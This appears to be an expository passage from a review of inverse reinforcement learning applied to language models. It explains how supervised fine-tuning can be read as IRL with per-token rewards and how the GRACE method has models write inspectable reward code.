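Researchers have begun to apply IRL directly to language models, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews this work. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning, a standard stage of training, is already a form of IRL. In this stage, a language model learns to reproduce example answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The paper shows that this training, though it looks like behavioural cloning, is equivalent under standard assumptions to a version of IQ-Learn, the IRL method that MAMQL builds on.

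We can see the connection from the soft value iteration formulas. Treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Adding a token has a certain outcome, so without discounting, Q is the reward plus the value V of the longer text. The log of an action's probability is Q − V, which gives

reward = log probability of the token + V(text so far) − V(text with the token added)

The two V terms are potential-based shaping, so they don't affect which policy is best. The log probabilities of a fine-tuned model are therefore already a reward that explains the example answers. *Beyond Imitation* uses this to recover a reward for each token, measures that reward relative to a baseline, and trains the model further on it.

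This makes fine-tuning more useful because a reward for each token shows which parts of an answer are good, which a comparison between whole answers does not. But the model may not have learned what the writers wanted. If they often made the same mistake in their example answers, that mistake would be probable and so have a high reward.

Language models can also help with IRL by writing reward functions as code. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had a language model write these functions based on expert demonstrations, then improved them through an evolutionary search. They tested this on simulated movement, instruction-following tasks in a grid world and tasks on Android phones, and report that the rewards were accurate and led to strong policies. Because the reward is code, a person can read it before an agent trains on it, and might notice that it rewards a familiar route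 when the task was to collect apples.
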